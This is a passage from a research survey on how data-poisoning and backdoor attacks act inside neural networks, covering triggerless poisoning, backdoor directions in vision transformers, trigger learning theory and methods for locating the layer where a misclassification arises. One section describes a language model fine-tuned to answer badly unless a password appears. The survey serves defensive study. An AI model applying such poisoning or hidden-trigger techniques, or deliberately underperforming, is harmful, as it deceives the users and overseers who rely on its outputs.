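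De Gaspari and colleagues report that effective poisons fell among images of the target's true class, while ineffective poisons overlapped with clean images of their own class. Label fitting cannot explain this, because the frozen network had not trained on the poisons. This is the best published evidence that poisons imitate the target, or at least its class.

De Gaspari and colleagues argue that attacks push poisons towards the true class across all layers, but their measure sums the distances over the layers, so it does not show at which layers the imitation occurs. Suppose there are three layers with equal weights, and a poison's distances to its own class are 0.30, 0.30 and 0.60, while its distances to the true class are 0.35, 0.33 and 0.20. The sums are 1.20 and 0.88, so the method assigns the poison to the true class, even though it is closer to its own class in two of the layers.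 Publishing the separate terms of the sum would largely show where the imitation occurs.

De Gaspari and colleagues also claim that an attack can succeed only if the poisons converge on the true class. This is plausible when the victim freezes the features, although similarity in the lower layers then has no effect of its own. MetaPoison's success in fine-tuning is a counterexample when the victim retrains every layer, at least for convergence in the penultimate features.

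The published feature plots for gradient matching show only the penultimate layer. *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2021) presents them for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. One horizontal axis is again the line between the class centroids. The other comes from principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most. The vertical axis shows the network's confidence. With 500 bullseye poisons and frozen features, the poisons overlap with the target, so such plots can reveal a collision. With gradient matching and training from scratch, the poisons cluster opposite the target without colliding with it, and the target moves a long way.

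The earlier *Witches' Brew* has no layer-by-layer pictures either. With a poisoning budget of 4%, it compares the poisons' distances to the target and to the centroid of their own class in a victim's feature space, and finds that they do not collide with the target. Geiping and colleagues describe the poisons as distributed like clean images. A filter that discarded the 500 most unusual of the 5,000 images in the class caught 248 poisons on average, compared with 200 expected by chance. The poisons therefore look nearly ordinary for their label in a trained victim, as label fitting would predict.

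A defence in the 2021 paper provides some evidence of how a network classifies poisons when it does not fit their labels. At each training step, Geiping and colleagues generated new poisons from part of the batch and trained the network to label both the poisons and their targets correctly. Gradient matching then succeeded in none of 20 trials, compared with 90% without the defence, and accuracy on clean images fell from 92.0% to 88.3%. The defended network assigned some poisons to the target's true class instead of their training label. This suggests that those images contain features of the true class, which an ordinary network overrides when it fits their labels. The comparison is imperfect because the attacker had prepared these poisons specifically for a defended network.

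*Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (2022) argues that poisons draw the target towards their class by mimicking the gradient of the mislabelled target. It compares how close effective and ineffective poisons are to the target in last-layer gradient space, where closeness can come from similar errors as well as similar features. *SAGE* instead looks for poisons by comparing training images with a few verified poisons and clean images, using the features of a separate network trained on CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-10, it found at least 480 of 500 poisons for every triggerless attack it tested. The poisons must therefore share something that a separate network can detect, but this could be a trace of how they were altered, unrelated to the target's appearance.

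## Where in the network a backdoor trigger takes effect

A triggerless attack changes the label the network gives to one image, so an experimenter has only one example in which to look for the change. With a backdoor, the network learns to respond to a pattern, and anyone who knows the pattern can add it to thousands of test images, compare each one with its clean copy, and average the differences at every layer.

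Most experiments on this question use dirty-label attacks, in which the attacker adds the trigger to training images from other classes and relabels them as the poison class.

A pattern can also change an image's label without any poisoning. *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (2026) analyses two classes with Gaussian noise. If the trigger does not overlap with the signal that separates the classes, a clean classifier gives triggered images the attacker's label at the rate Φ(−S), where S is the strength of the signal relative to the noise and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A trigger that points against the signal of the image's own class can change the clean classifier's answer, but the paper does not count this as a backdoor. Experimenters should therefore also run the same triggered images through a clean network.

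### A backdoor direction at each layer

*Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* (Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues, 2026) traces triggers through networks that cut an image into patches and represent each patch as a vector, called a token. An extra class token gathers information from the others, and the final classifier uses only that token. The network has 12 blocks, each of which adds its output to the tokens it receives. Within a block, attention moves information between tokens, and a small network then processes each token separately.

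For a set of clean images x with triggered copies x′, the backdoor direction at layer l is the average difference in activations:

r_l = average of h_l(x′) − h_l(x)

Karayalçin and colleagues computed the direction for the class token alone and for all tokens together. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) defines it the same way but scales it to length one.

Such an average exists even if the network ignores the trigger, so Karayalçin and colleagues tested whether it affects the answer. They added r_l to the activations of clean test images and counted how many received the poison class, then subtracted it from triggered images and counted how many got their correct label back. In a separate test, they scaled one layer's direction to length one and replaced every weight matrix W that writes into the tokens with

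W − r rᵀW

The outputs of the new matrix have no component along r.

They report averages for 33 networks in which the original attack succeeded at least 90% of the time. Adding the all-token direction made the networks assign 93.7% of clean images to the poison class, and subtracting it restored the correct label for 53.8% of triggered images. The class-token direction had weaker effects, with corresponding rates of 67.6% and 21.3%. Removing the direction from the weights reduced the attack success rate from 97.7% to 6.7%, while clean accuracy fell only from 82.8% to 82.0%. Removal worked less well against an attack that blends a fixed picture into the whole image, which still succeeded 53.9% of the time on the 100-class CIFAR-100 dataset at a 5% poison budget.

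Clean accuracy doesn't reveal all of the damage, however. In a network with 100 classes, forgetting one class lowers accuracy by at most one percentage point. The appendix lists recall, the share of a class's genuine images that the network classifies correctly, evidently for the poison class. On CIFAR-100 with 5% poison, removing the direction reduced recall from 75% to 14% for WaNet, an attack that warps the image slightly, and from 90% to zero for TrojanNN, which uses a fixed patch. In those networks, the edit removed much or all of the ability to predict the poison class along with the backdoor. On TinyImageNet with 10% poison, recall for TrojanNN fell only from 92% to 88%, which is better evidence that the direction is specific to the trigger. Because the edit changes every block at once, it does not show which block matters.

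### The layers where the trigger becomes readable

Adding the class-token direction one layer at a time shows more clearly how deep in the network the trigger takes effect. Adding it in early layers has little effect. The success rate then climbs sharply over two or three layers, and which layers these are depends on the attack. For SSBA, which adds a faint pattern that differs from image to image, the climb began at layer 5 or 6 on all three datasets. In two other transformer designs, the direction for a small fixed patch worked only in the last few layers, while the direction for WaNet worked from around the middle layers onward.

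Karayalçin and colleagues attribute the difference to how the network can detect each trigger. A faint disturbance spread across the image may be detectable in each token separately, so information about it can reach the class token early. A patch or a fixed picture looks different in different positions, so the network needs position-dependent detectors for its parts.

When all tokens are used, the direction for a fixed trigger works from the earliest layers. The first step from pixels to tokens is linear, so for a fixed patch the average difference at that point is the patch's representation minus that of the average background it covers. Adding this difference to a clean image's tokens is almost the same as pasting the patch onto the image. The early effect therefore doesn't show that the network has already recognised the trigger, which the later layers still have to do.

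Karayalçin and colleagues found a similar pattern without using the trigger. They searched for tiny pixel changes that made clean images change class, and compared the resulting shift in the class token with the backdoor direction. In the WaNet network trained on CIFAR-100 with 5% poison, 60 of 3,200 images ended up in the poison class. The average cosine between their shift and the backdoor direction was 0.05 at layer 5 and 0.68 at layer 6. For images that ended up in other classes, it was −0.12 at layer 6. For BadNet, which uses a small patch, the average for images that reached the poison class was only 0.03 at layer 6 and rose to 0.27 at layer 11. Small pixel changes can apparently activate the detector for WaNet's faint warp, but they cannot easily imitate BadNet's visible patch.

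The weights of the early blocks also differ between attacks. Because every block adds to the same running total, an early block can add directly to the direction that the final classifier uses to score a class. In networks backdoored with WaNet or with BPP, which coarsens the image's colours, the early blocks' output weights aligned unusually well with the poison class's direction. The result for SSBA was borderline, and TrojanNN showed no clear sign of this alignment.

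This is the most detailed layer-by-layer evidence on image backdoors here, but the method requires knowing the trigger, and Karayalçin and colleagues tested only dirty-label attacks. A clean-label backdoor might become readable at a different depth.

### How similar the final features become

*Safety-Efficacy Trade Off* makes a stronger claim about the penultimate layer, that triggered test images and poisons become near-clones of each other there. Its theory treats a very wide network as kernel regression, which predicts by adding up a weighted similarity k to every training example. Suppose m poisons with the numerical label y sit almost exactly at a point ζ. They change the output for a triggered input x_0 by

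Δf = k(x_0, ζ) · y · m / (nλ + k(ζ, ζ) m)

where n is the size of the training set and λ is the strength of the penalty on large coefficients. The effect at first grows in proportion to the number of poisons and then levels off.

If similarity falls off with distance r as exp(−r²/2ℓ²), where ℓ sets how quickly it fades, then the squared slope of the output at x_0 is

(r²/ℓ⁴) (Δf)²

This slope supplies the main part of the loss's curvature, which some detection methods inspect. (For squared loss, the other part is zero when the output equals the label.) The poisons create a peak in the output. A triggered input close to them lies near the top, where the slope is small, so the backdoor is both more effective and harder for these methods to detect. With ℓ = 1 and a peak of height 1, an input at distance 1 has an output change of 0.61 and a squared slope of 0.37. At distance 0.1, the output change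 is 0.995 and the squared slope is only 0.01.

The evidence comes from a 110-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, with 1% of the data poisoned and an L-shaped mark as the trigger. On clean images, the average features of the nine other classes lay 5.1 to 6.2 units from those of the poison class. Adding the trigger reduced these distances to between 1.1 and 1.8 units. A clean image of the poison class typically lies 2.2 units from its own class average, so the trigger moved the other classes' averages to within the poison class's usual spread.

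"Near-clone" still seems too strong a term for how closely triggered images resemble clean images of the poison class. Adding the trigger to images already in that class moved their average in the penultimate layer by 1.9 units, even though their label did not need to change. The trigger therefore has an effect on this layer that is separate from changing the label.

The measured distances also differ slightly from r in the theory, which is the distance from a triggered input to the poisons. The experiment measured distances to the clean average of the poison class. The spread of the triggered images is more relevant, and it was narrower, at 1.0 to 1.7 units in the nine other classes compared with 1.8 to 2.6 for clean images. But the paper does not quantify how much the remaining differences affect the theory. Without an estimate of ℓ for the trained network, we cannot tell whether one unit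 is a short distance. Even a small distance in features may not be enough, because the slope in pixels also depends on how strongly each pixel moves the features.

Li and Liu (2024), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Backdoor Poisoning Attacks in Convolutional Neural Networks*, found less overlap between triggered images and clean images of the poison class on CIFAR-10 with 5% of the data poisoned. The two groups did not cluster together in the paper's plot, and most of the triggered images pointed the opposite way from the clean ones along the main direction of variation.

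The two results may be compatible. A compact group can lie 1.5 units from a class average, inside a cloud with a typical radius of 2.2, and still be separate from that cloud along one direction. Li and Liu made their plot with t-SNE, which preserves neighbourhoods better than distances, so the gap may look wider than it is. The results also came from different networks, triggers and poison budgets. The disagreement matters for defences that detect poisons by looking for a separate cluster or an unusual direction in feature space.

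### When the backdoor works before it shows

*Safety-Efficacy Trade Off* also looked for the trigger in the input Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to pairs of pixels. Its top eigenvector is the pattern of pixel changes along which the loss curves most. With enough poison, this eigenvector resembles the trigger. On both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the attack began to succeed at poison fractions too low for the resemblance to appear. At those fractions, a defender who inspects only that eigenvector would miss a working backdoor.

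Part of this gap may come from looking at only one eigenvector. In CIFAR-10 runs with a penalty on steep slopes in the loss, the third eigenvector matched the trigger best at 0.8% poison, the second at 1%, and the first only at 2%. A defender who checked several eigenvectors could have found the pattern at lower poison rates. The experiments also did not measure the gap alongside the distance r, so they do not show that near-clones cause the gap.

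A trigger that people can hardly see may still show up clearly in the Hessian. When the trigger was a faint warp, the Hessian's top eigenvector showed a grid even when only 0.1% of the training data was poisoned.

The penalty on steep slopes can also weaken the backdoor itself, but longer training partly undoes this. At 2% poison, the strongest penalty reported held the backdoor's success rate to 6.6% after 90 passes through the data. After 450 passes, the success rate had risen to 70.7%, and clean accuracy had risen from 75.2% to 79.1%.

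### A race between the trigger and the class features

Li and Liu's theory explains how a small number of poisons can teach a network a trigger. They consider two classes and images made of separate patches. One patch contains one of K useful features, and its sign gives the label. The others contain noise. The attacker replaces a noise patch with the trigger v in n_p of the n training images and flips their labels. The network computes

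F(x) = Σ_c Σ_p φ(w_c·x_p)

where x_p is a patch, w_c is a filter, and φ is z³/3 for small z and a straight line for larger values. Training changes only the filters, which start from small random weights of scale σ.

Let g = w_c·v be a filter's response to the trigger. Early in training, leaving out constant factors, it grows as

dg/dt = (n_p/n) ||v||² g²

The solution stays small for a long time and then shoots up at about t = n/(n_p ||v||² g(0)). Since g(0) is roughly σ||v||, the network learns the trigger after a time of about n/(n_p σ ||v||³). Each useful feature, with length one, appears in about n/K images, so learning it takes about K/σ. The trigger wins the race if

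||v||³ is much larger than n/(n_p K)

With ten features and 1% poison, the right-hand side is 10, so the trigger must be well over 2.2 times as long as a feature. The poisoned images have an advantage because they all contain the same vector, while the clean images divide their influence among K features.

The formal theorem uses a slightly stricter condition, with ||v||² in place of ||v||³. Under that condition, the trained network will, with high probability, classify clean images correctly and assign triggered ones to the poison class. The theorem also assumes that the trigger and all the features are at right angles to one another, that poisons form a vanishing share of the data, and that nP²K is much smaller than √d, where n is the number of images, P the number of patches in each image, K the number of features, and d the number of values in each patch. With 1,000 images, ten patches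 and ten features, each patch would need far more than a trillion values, while an entire CIFAR-10 image has 3,072. The theorem supports the mechanism but cannot predict how much poison a real network needs. Because the network it analyzes has only one trained layer, the theory can explain when a network learns the trigger but not at what depth.

Their experiments fit the idea of a race. On CIFAR-10, the loss on poisons fell faster than the loss on clean images during the first five passes through the data. Results on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, are harder to explain by the poison fraction alone. If the stated rates are shares of the whole training set, 200 poisons gave a success rate of 69% among 2,000 images but 99% among 4,000 or 10,000. The theory's learning time depends on the fraction, which was highest in the smallest set. The larger sets may have had higher success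 rates because each pass contains more training steps, which gives the network more time to learn the trigger.

### A password in a language model

Fay, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Holes in Latent Space*, studied a backdoor whose trigger restores good performance. They fine-tuned two language models, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, to answer questions badly unless the prompt contained a password. They then compared the activations of the prompt's last token without the password (locked) and with it (unlocked).

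Their measure, persistent homology, describes the shape of a cloud of points. It joins any two points within a chosen distance of each other and gradually increases that distance. As the distance grows, clusters merge, and loops form and later fill in. For example, the corners of a square with sides of length 1 form a loop at distance 1, which fills in at about 1.41, when the diagonals connect. In this study, each point is the activation vector for one prompt. The table shows how much the password's presence changes the average distance at which loops form.

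| Layer | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| 8 | −0.34 | −0.19 |
| 16 | −0.05 | +0.04 |
| 24 | −0.12 | +0.67 |
| 32 | −0.98 | +14.65 |

With the password, Llama 3 had more loops at all five layers measured, and they formed at shorter distances at every layer. Mistral had more loops at four of the five layers, but they formed at shorter distances only in its early layers and at longer distances from layer 16 onwards. Fay and colleagues' general claim that adversarial conditions consistently compress the small-scale structure of activations therefore holds less well for this backdoor than their abstract suggests.

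The large value in Mistral's last layer may partly reflect larger activations, because doubling every activation would double all these distances without changing the shape. A simple classifier could perfectly separate the two states in Mistral, but it received summaries of large samples of activations and might not work on a single prompt. The password also changes the text, which could alter the activations even without a backdoor. Running the same prompts through the models before fine-tuning would show how much of the difference comes from the backdoor.

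### Comparison with triggerless poisoning

The layer-by-layer sum of gradients applies to both backdoor and triggerless attacks, but a backdoor poison has an advantage from the first layer on because it contains the same pattern as the triggered test image. The pattern's dot product with itself is the ||v||² in Li and Liu's growth rate. A triggerless attacker has to search for pixel changes that produce a similar alignment with the target.

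The backdoor direction is harder to apply to triggerless attacks. Their target image has no triggered copy, so one has to compare a clean network with a poisoned one. This is feasible after fine-tuning, when both networks start from the same weights, but not after training from scratch. One could measure how far the target image moves between the two networks at each layer, then subtract the average movement of clean images in its true class.

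Even after fine-tuning, a direction taken from a single image is weaker evidence. Karayalçin and colleagues computed their direction on training images and tested it on others. With only one target, an experimenter has to compute and test the direction on the same image, and can easily find some direction whose removal changes that image's label.

Layer depths in different architectures are not directly comparable. In Huang and colleagues' MetaPoison example, the target image's representation crossed into the wrong class at the last hidden layer of a small convolutional network. In vision transformers, the layer at which a backdoor can be detected depends on the trigger, and it can be detected in the class token only after attention has moved the information there.

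Nor do near-clones seem necessary for a triggerless attack, since gradient matching succeeds without a collision in the penultimate layer.

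## How to find the layer where a classification goes wrong

An experimenter can read the activations at each layer of a poisoned network to see where the error becomes visible. To find the layer whose weights cause the error, the experimenter has to change part of the network and see whether the target's label changes.

### Linear probes

A linear probe is a small classifier that an experimenter trains on the activations of one hidden layer, leaving the network itself unchanged. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, fit one at each layer l, with class probabilities

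softmax(W h_l(x) + b)

where softmax is the same step from scores to probabilities as in the final classifier. They tried this on ResNet-50, a 50-layer network trained on ImageNet. The probes' error on held-out images fell from 94% after the first residual block (a group of layers whose output the network adds to its input) to 31% after the last. Part of the improvement may come from larger probes, because each probe used one average per channel and the number of channels rose from 256 to 2,048. But the error also fell from 77% to 51% across six blocks that all had 1,024 channels.

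Each layer computes its output from the layers below, so it can lose information about the class but cannot add any. A lower probe error at a deeper layer therefore means only that a linear classifier can use the information more easily. A low error also does not show that training produced the useful features, because Alain and Bengio's probe error fell from 8% to 2% along the layers of a handwritten-digit network that still had its random starting weights.

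To find the layer where a poisoning attack affects a target image, an experimenter would fit probes at each layer of a clean and a poisoned network, using the same clean images for both, then compare the target's lead for its true class at each layer. Fitting the probes on the poisoned training set would amount to last-layer retraining at that depth, so the poisons could make a probe misclassify the target even if the network's features for it were normal.

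Probes also need testing on images they did not train on, because early layers have so many activations that a probe can fit almost any labels. *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty* (Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur, 2021) reports that a linear probe could separate all the CIFAR-10 training images after the first convolution of VGG16, a 16-layer network. Alain and Bengio suggest using a random subset of the activations or averaging each channel over the image, though averaging discards the positions of features.

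Even an accurate probe may rely on information that the network does not use. Suppose a layer has one unit for wing shape and one for a blue background, and the next layer gives the background unit a weight of zero. If poisoning changes only the target's wing activation, a probe that relies on the background still labels the target "airplane", although the network no longer does. One test is to remove the probe's direction from the activations and run the remaining layers. If the scores barely change, the network was probably not using that direction.

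### The target's neighbours at each layer

In *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors*, Papernot and McDaniel (2018) find the k training images at each layer whose activations are closest in direction to the test image's, using k = 75, and collect their labels. For each candidate label, they count the neighbours across all layers that have a different label, and compare this count with the counts for a separate set of correctly labelled images. They predict the label whose count looks most normal.

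Papernot and McDaniel designed the neighbour method for adversarial examples, which are test images that an attacker alters to fool a trained network. On handwritten digits altered by one attack, the network's accuracy was 0.7%, while the neighbour method reached 94.4% because many neighbours in the early layers still belonged to the true class. Against another attack, the method reached only 16.8%. Attackers who know about the method can also target the neighbours. Papernot and McDaniel fooled it on 70% of a set of house-number photographs by making each image's first-layer activations resemble those of an image from another class, although many of the altered images also looked ambiguous to people.

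Poisoning leaves the target input unaltered, so the useful comparison is between the target's neighbours in a clean network and its neighbours in a poisoned one. Papernot and McDaniel reason that whenever a network misclassifies an input, some layer must have moved it from the correct class towards the wrong one. When only the last layer is retrained, this is true only if the final classifier counts as a layer, because the hidden layers don't change. The movement may also build up over several layers, so there may be no single layer where the classification goes wrong.

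Baldock and colleagues used the neighbours' labels to calculate a single number for each image, its prediction depth. They take a majority-style vote among the 30 nearest training images at the input, at selected hidden layers and at the output. The prediction depth is the earliest layer from which every vote agrees with the network's final answer, whether or not that answer is right. If every vote matches that answer, including the vote on raw pixels, the image has a depth of zero.

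Prediction depths were highly consistent between networks with different random starting weights, which helps when the clean and poisoned networks come from separate training runs. But the depths depend on the training method, so a clean network is a fair comparison only if it was trained with the same settings as the poisoned one. When Baldock and colleagues used very small steps and a loss that falls to zero as soon as the label is right, the training images grouped by class only in the last layers. *Towards Difficulty-Aware Analysis of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) presents a tool for inspecting classifiers that still uses prediction depth, with approximate neighbour searches and fewer dimensions to save time.

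### Reading the votes in an example

Suppose an experimenter finds the target's ten nearest neighbours at each of five layers and counts how many belong to its true class. The rest belong to the poison class.

| Network | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 5 | 6 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
| Poisoned | 5 | 6 | 8 | 7 | 1 |

The clean network labels the target correctly, and the poisoned one assigns it to the poison class. If the tie at layer 1 counts as no decision, the prediction depth is 2 in the clean network and 5 in the poisoned one.

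The divergence at layer 4 is weak evidence. If each neighbour independently had an 80% chance of coming from the true class in both networks, the two counts would still differ by two or more about 39% of the time. Real neighbours are not independent, so a better check is to train several clean networks and see how much the count at layer 4 varies among them. If the count rarely falls below nine, a count of seven deserves attention.

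The gap of ten to one at layer 5 is too large for that explanation. It shows that the target has different neighbours there, but the target itself may not have moved. In a feature-collision attack on frozen features, nine poisons can surround a target whose activations are exactly the same in both networks. To rule this out, the experimenter has to use the same clean images as possible neighbours in both networks. In last-layer retraining, the two rows of the table would then be identical. (Peri, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Deep k-NN Defense Against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks*, apply a neighbour vote to the training images instead, to filter out poisons.)

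Even if the target has moved, the flip does not prove that training changed the weights of layer 5, because unchanged weights could have amplified the small difference at layer 4. The votes can also make a gradual movement look sudden. For example, suppose two tight clusters of images are at 0 and 1 on a line, and the target is at 0.1, 0.3, 0.45 and 0.55 in four successive layers. All ten neighbours come from the cluster at 0 in the first three layers and from the cluster at 1 in the fourth, although the last move was the smallest.

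The flip also doesn't fully explain the final label, because a point can lie on the opposite side of the boundary from its nearest neighbours, as in the earlier examples with frozen features. The experimenter should therefore report distances and scores along with the votes.

### Late flips in clean networks

Baldock and colleagues found that some ordinary mistakes of clean networks show the same late switch between classes that Huang and colleagues proposed as a sign of a poisoned target, which makes that sign less reliable. In the early layers of 18-layer ResNets trained on CIFAR-10, most neighbours of certain unseen images belonged to the images' true class, but later layers mistook the images for another class. Of the 100 images that best fitted this pattern, the networks labelled 25% correctly, while a vote among neighbours at layer 4 labelled 98% correctly.

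The 98% partly reflects how they chose the images, since one criterion was that the votes settled on the correct label early when the image was in the training set. But such images exist in clean data, so a late flip by itself cannot identify a poisoned target.

Baldock and colleagues also found that predictions that settled in late layers varied more between networks trained on different random subsets of the data. Similarly, Xu and colleagues found that images on which clean networks' predictions waver are often easier to attack. Measuring prediction depth and attack success on the same targets would show whether depth predicts success.

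### Splicing a clean and a poisoned network

The most direct intervention combines layers from a clean network and a poisoned one. The experimenter runs the target through the first l layers of the clean network, passes the result to the remaining layers of the poisoned one, and repeats this for every l. When l = 0, every layer comes from the poisoned network. As l rises, the combined network should at some point classify the target correctly. The experimenter then repeats the series with the poisoned layers first and the clean layers after them.

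The two series may point to different layers. Suppose the target's margin is 3.5 in the clean network, and poisoning the five layers lowers it by 1, 1, 1, 2 and 1, to −2.5. If we restore clean layers from the bottom, the margin rises to −1.5, −0.5 and then 0.5, so the label recovers at layer 3. If we restore them from the top, the margin rises to −1.5 and then 0.5, so the label recovers at layer 4. The layer where the label recovers depends on the order, but the change in the margin at each step shows that layer 4 contributed most. In a real network, the effects of different layers do not simply add up, so the changes in the margin may also differ between the two series.

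Splicing works only if the two networks use their units in the same way, which usually means they started from the same weights. Suppose two clean networks each have a last hidden layer of two units. In the first, unit 1 responds to wings and gives the airplane score, and unit 2 responds to frog skin and gives the frog score. The second has the same two units in the opposite order, and its final classifier matches that order. An airplane has features (3, 1) in the first network and (1, 3) in the second, and both label it correctly. But if we pass the first network's features to the second network's classifier, the airplane score is 1 and the frog score is 3, so the spliced network labels the airplane a frog.

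A trained network can still depend heavily on its starting weights. In *Are All Layers Created Equal?* (2019), Zhang, Bengio and Singer trained a network with three hidden layers on handwritten digits, then replaced the weights of one layer at a time. New random weights in any layer reduced accuracy to the level of guessing. Restoring a layer's random starting weights seriously reduced accuracy only for the first layer.

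End-to-end fine-tuning suits splicing well because the clean and poisoned networks can start from the same pretrained weights. Networks trained from scratch can also share starting weights and example order, but small differences between them may grow over thousands of training steps. In either case, the experimenter should run ordinary test images through every splice. If accuracy on them drops at a splice, the label it gives the target is weak evidence of where the classification goes wrong.

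When the starting weights differ, one can insert a small trained layer to translate between the networks. *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations* (2021) uses such layers to compare how networks represent images. But the results can mislead. Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023), in *Model Stitching*, could feed a late layer of one small ResNet into a much earlier layer of another and still get high accuracy. They suspect that the added layer produces different activations from the ones the second network normally computes at that point, and that these happen to give similar answers. In poisoning cases, the added layer may also mistranslate the target, because it learns from many ordinary images and high accuracy on those does not guarantee that it translates one particular target correctly.

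### Testing features and classifier separately

A simpler splice cuts the network once, just below the final classifier. Combining clean or poisoned features with a clean or poisoned final classifier gives four networks. Comparing the target's label across the four shows whether the features or the decision boundary causes the error. The table gives the labels we would expect after a successful attack.

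| Features | Final classifier | Last-layer retraining | End-to-end fine-tuning | Training from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Clean | True class | True class | True class |
| Clean | Poisoned | Poison class | True class | Uncertain |
| Poisoned | Clean | True class | Poison class | Probably poison class |
| Poisoned | Poisoned | Poison class | Poison class | Probably poison class |

The last-layer retraining column follows from the features being frozen, and the fine-tuning column follows from the results of Shafahi and colleagues. This test would measure the effect on the target directly, unlike their rotation angles.

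When two networks are trained from scratch, their final classifiers usually can't be swapped. The experimenter can instead freeze each network's features and train two new final classifiers on each set, one with clean data and one with poisoned data. This tests something slightly different, since none of the new classifiers is the one the victim trained. If the target has moved deep into the poison class's region, as the published plots for gradient matching suggest, a classifier trained with clean data on the poisoned network's features should still assign it to the poison class. The result for clean features and poisoned data depends on whether those poisons also work against frozen features.

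The scores matter more than the labels here too. Suppose the clean network scores airplane 2 points above frog for an image of an airplane. The poisoned classifier alone lowers this lead by 1.2, and the poisoned features alone lower it by 1.4. Both mixed networks still label the image correctly, with leads of 0.8 and 0.6, so from the labels alone, neither part would seem responsible. But if the effects add up, the fully poisoned network has a lead of −0.6 and misclassifies the image. The leads in the four networks also give the three terms of the earlier formula for the change in the lead.

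### Resetting a layer and patching activations

After fine-tuning, the experimenter can also restore one layer's pretrained weights, leave the other layers poisoned, and measure how much the target's margin recovers. If the correct label returns, that layer's poisoned weights were necessary for the error, given the other layers. They may not have been sufficient on their own, because an error that passes through several layers can disappear when any one of them changes.

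If no single reset restores the label, the error may depend on several layers that can compensate for one another. Zhang and colleagues found a similar pattern in ordinary accuracy. Resetting one residual block at a time in a 152-layer ResNet raised its error on CIFAR-10 from 8.5% to only 8.7% on average, but resetting all the individually harmless layers together gave poor results. The size of the weight changes is also an unreliable guide. In their smaller network for digits, the distance a layer had moved from its starting weights had no obvious relation to how much resetting it hurt accuracy. Splicing at every layer of the small AlexNet of Shafahi and colleagues would therefore be a better way to find which layers moved the target than comparing the weights.

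A reset can also restore the label just by making the network worse at recognising the poison class. The experimenter should check how well the altered network still labels clean images of that class.

Activation patching copies activations from one run into another without changing any weights. Copying the target's activations for a whole layer from the clean network into the poisoned one gives the same result as a splice, provided that no connection skips past that layer. The advantage of patching is that the experimenter can copy a few channels or positions at a time to narrow the search within a layer.

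Copying only part of a layer can create activations that never occur on real images. Suppose two units always have equal values, and a unit in the next layer computes the first minus the second, so it is normally zero. The target's values are (1, 1) in the poisoned network and (3, 3) in the clean one. Copying only the first clean value into the poisoned network gives (3, 1), and the next unit's value jumps to 2. If the label then changes, this artificial jump may be the cause, rather than the clean activation itself. Comparing the patched values with the combinations that real images produce would reveal the problem. Patching in activations from other images as a control would also reveal it, by showing how often the label changes for unrelated reasons.

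The clearest recent example in poisoned networks is Karayalçin and colleagues' work on backdoor directions in vision transformers. For each network, they choose the layer where the combined success of adding and subtracting the direction rises most from the previous layer. This finds where the direction starts to affect the answer, which is not necessarily where training changed the weights most. They also note that subtracting the direction in a late layer may only stop the network from ever predicting the poison class, which would restore the labels of triggered images without specifically undoing the trigger.

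### Where networks store mislabelled examples

Research on how networks memorise training images with deliberately wrong labels provides more evidence about layers. A clean-label poison poses a related problem, because the network may have to fit a label that some of the image's features contradict. The target image is different because its misclassification is only a side effect of training.

Baldock and colleagues trained VGG16 networks on CIFAR-10 after randomising 40% of the labels. In the early layers, the neighbours of the mislabelled images mostly came from the images' original classes. The false labels became the most common labels among the neighbours only in later layers.

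Stephenson, Padhy and colleagues (2021) reached a similar result in *On the geometry of generalization and memorization in deep neural networks* by measuring how easily a linear classifier could separate the classes at each layer. They trained a VGG-16 on CIFAR-100 with some of the labels shuffled. The early layers still grouped the mislabelled images by their true classes, and grouping by the false labels appeared abruptly in the last layers. When they reset only the final convolutional layer to its weights from earlier in training, the network recovered more than 90% of the best test accuracy it had reached before memorising the false labels. They concluded that memorisation occurs mainly in the deeper layers.

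Maini, Mozer and colleagues (2023), in *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?*, dispute this. They randomly mislabelled 10% of the training images, then trained two ResNets and a small vision transformer on the full set. They compared the gradients that clean and mislabelled images produced in each layer. The mislabelled images contributed about as much as all the clean images together, and no layer stood out as receiving much more from the mislabelled ones. In a nine-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10, the two groups' average gradients pointed in nearly opposite directions in every layer while the network was learning the false labels. Much of their effect cancels out, so large gradients do not locate memorisation well.

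Maini and colleagues then rewound one layer at a time, resetting its weights to their values from earlier in training. The network had learned fewer than 20% of the false labels by the thirtieth pass through the data, yet rewinding a single late layer to a point before then hardly reduced the network's accuracy on those labels. The layers that did matter varied with the network's design, and they were much the same for clean images as for mislabeled ones.

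Their strongest evidence comes from retraining. They reset one layer to its starting weights, froze the others, and trained the reset layer only on correctly labelled images. For most layers, including the last few, the network still gave nearly all the mislabelled images their false labels. The other layers must therefore already have contained the information needed to reproduce those labels.

If the network still gives the false labels after a layer is retrained, it doesn't need that layer alone to produce them, though another layer may contain the same information. Maini and colleagues point out that the layer isn't necessarily responsible if the false labels disappear, because retraining may just have found a different solution. When they retrained the fifth layer of a network for handwritten digits, accuracy on the mislabelled images passed 70% during retraining but ended below 10%.

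The experiment would adapt easily to poisoning. One could reset one layer of the poisoned network, retrain that layer without the poisons, and test the target again. If the network still assigned the target to the poison class, the other layers would be enough to maintain the error.

The two sides partly measure different things. Neighbours and separability show where a false label becomes visible, while retraining shows whether the network needs what a particular layer has stored about the example. A false label can become visible late even if weights throughout the network contribute to it. The rewinding results are harder to reconcile, but the experiments differed. Stephenson and colleagues used 100 classes and up to 1,000 passes through the data, while Maini and colleagues used a different network design, ten classes and 50 passes. Stephenson and colleagues also emphasised the recovery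 of test accuracy, while Maini and colleagues measured how many false labels survived.

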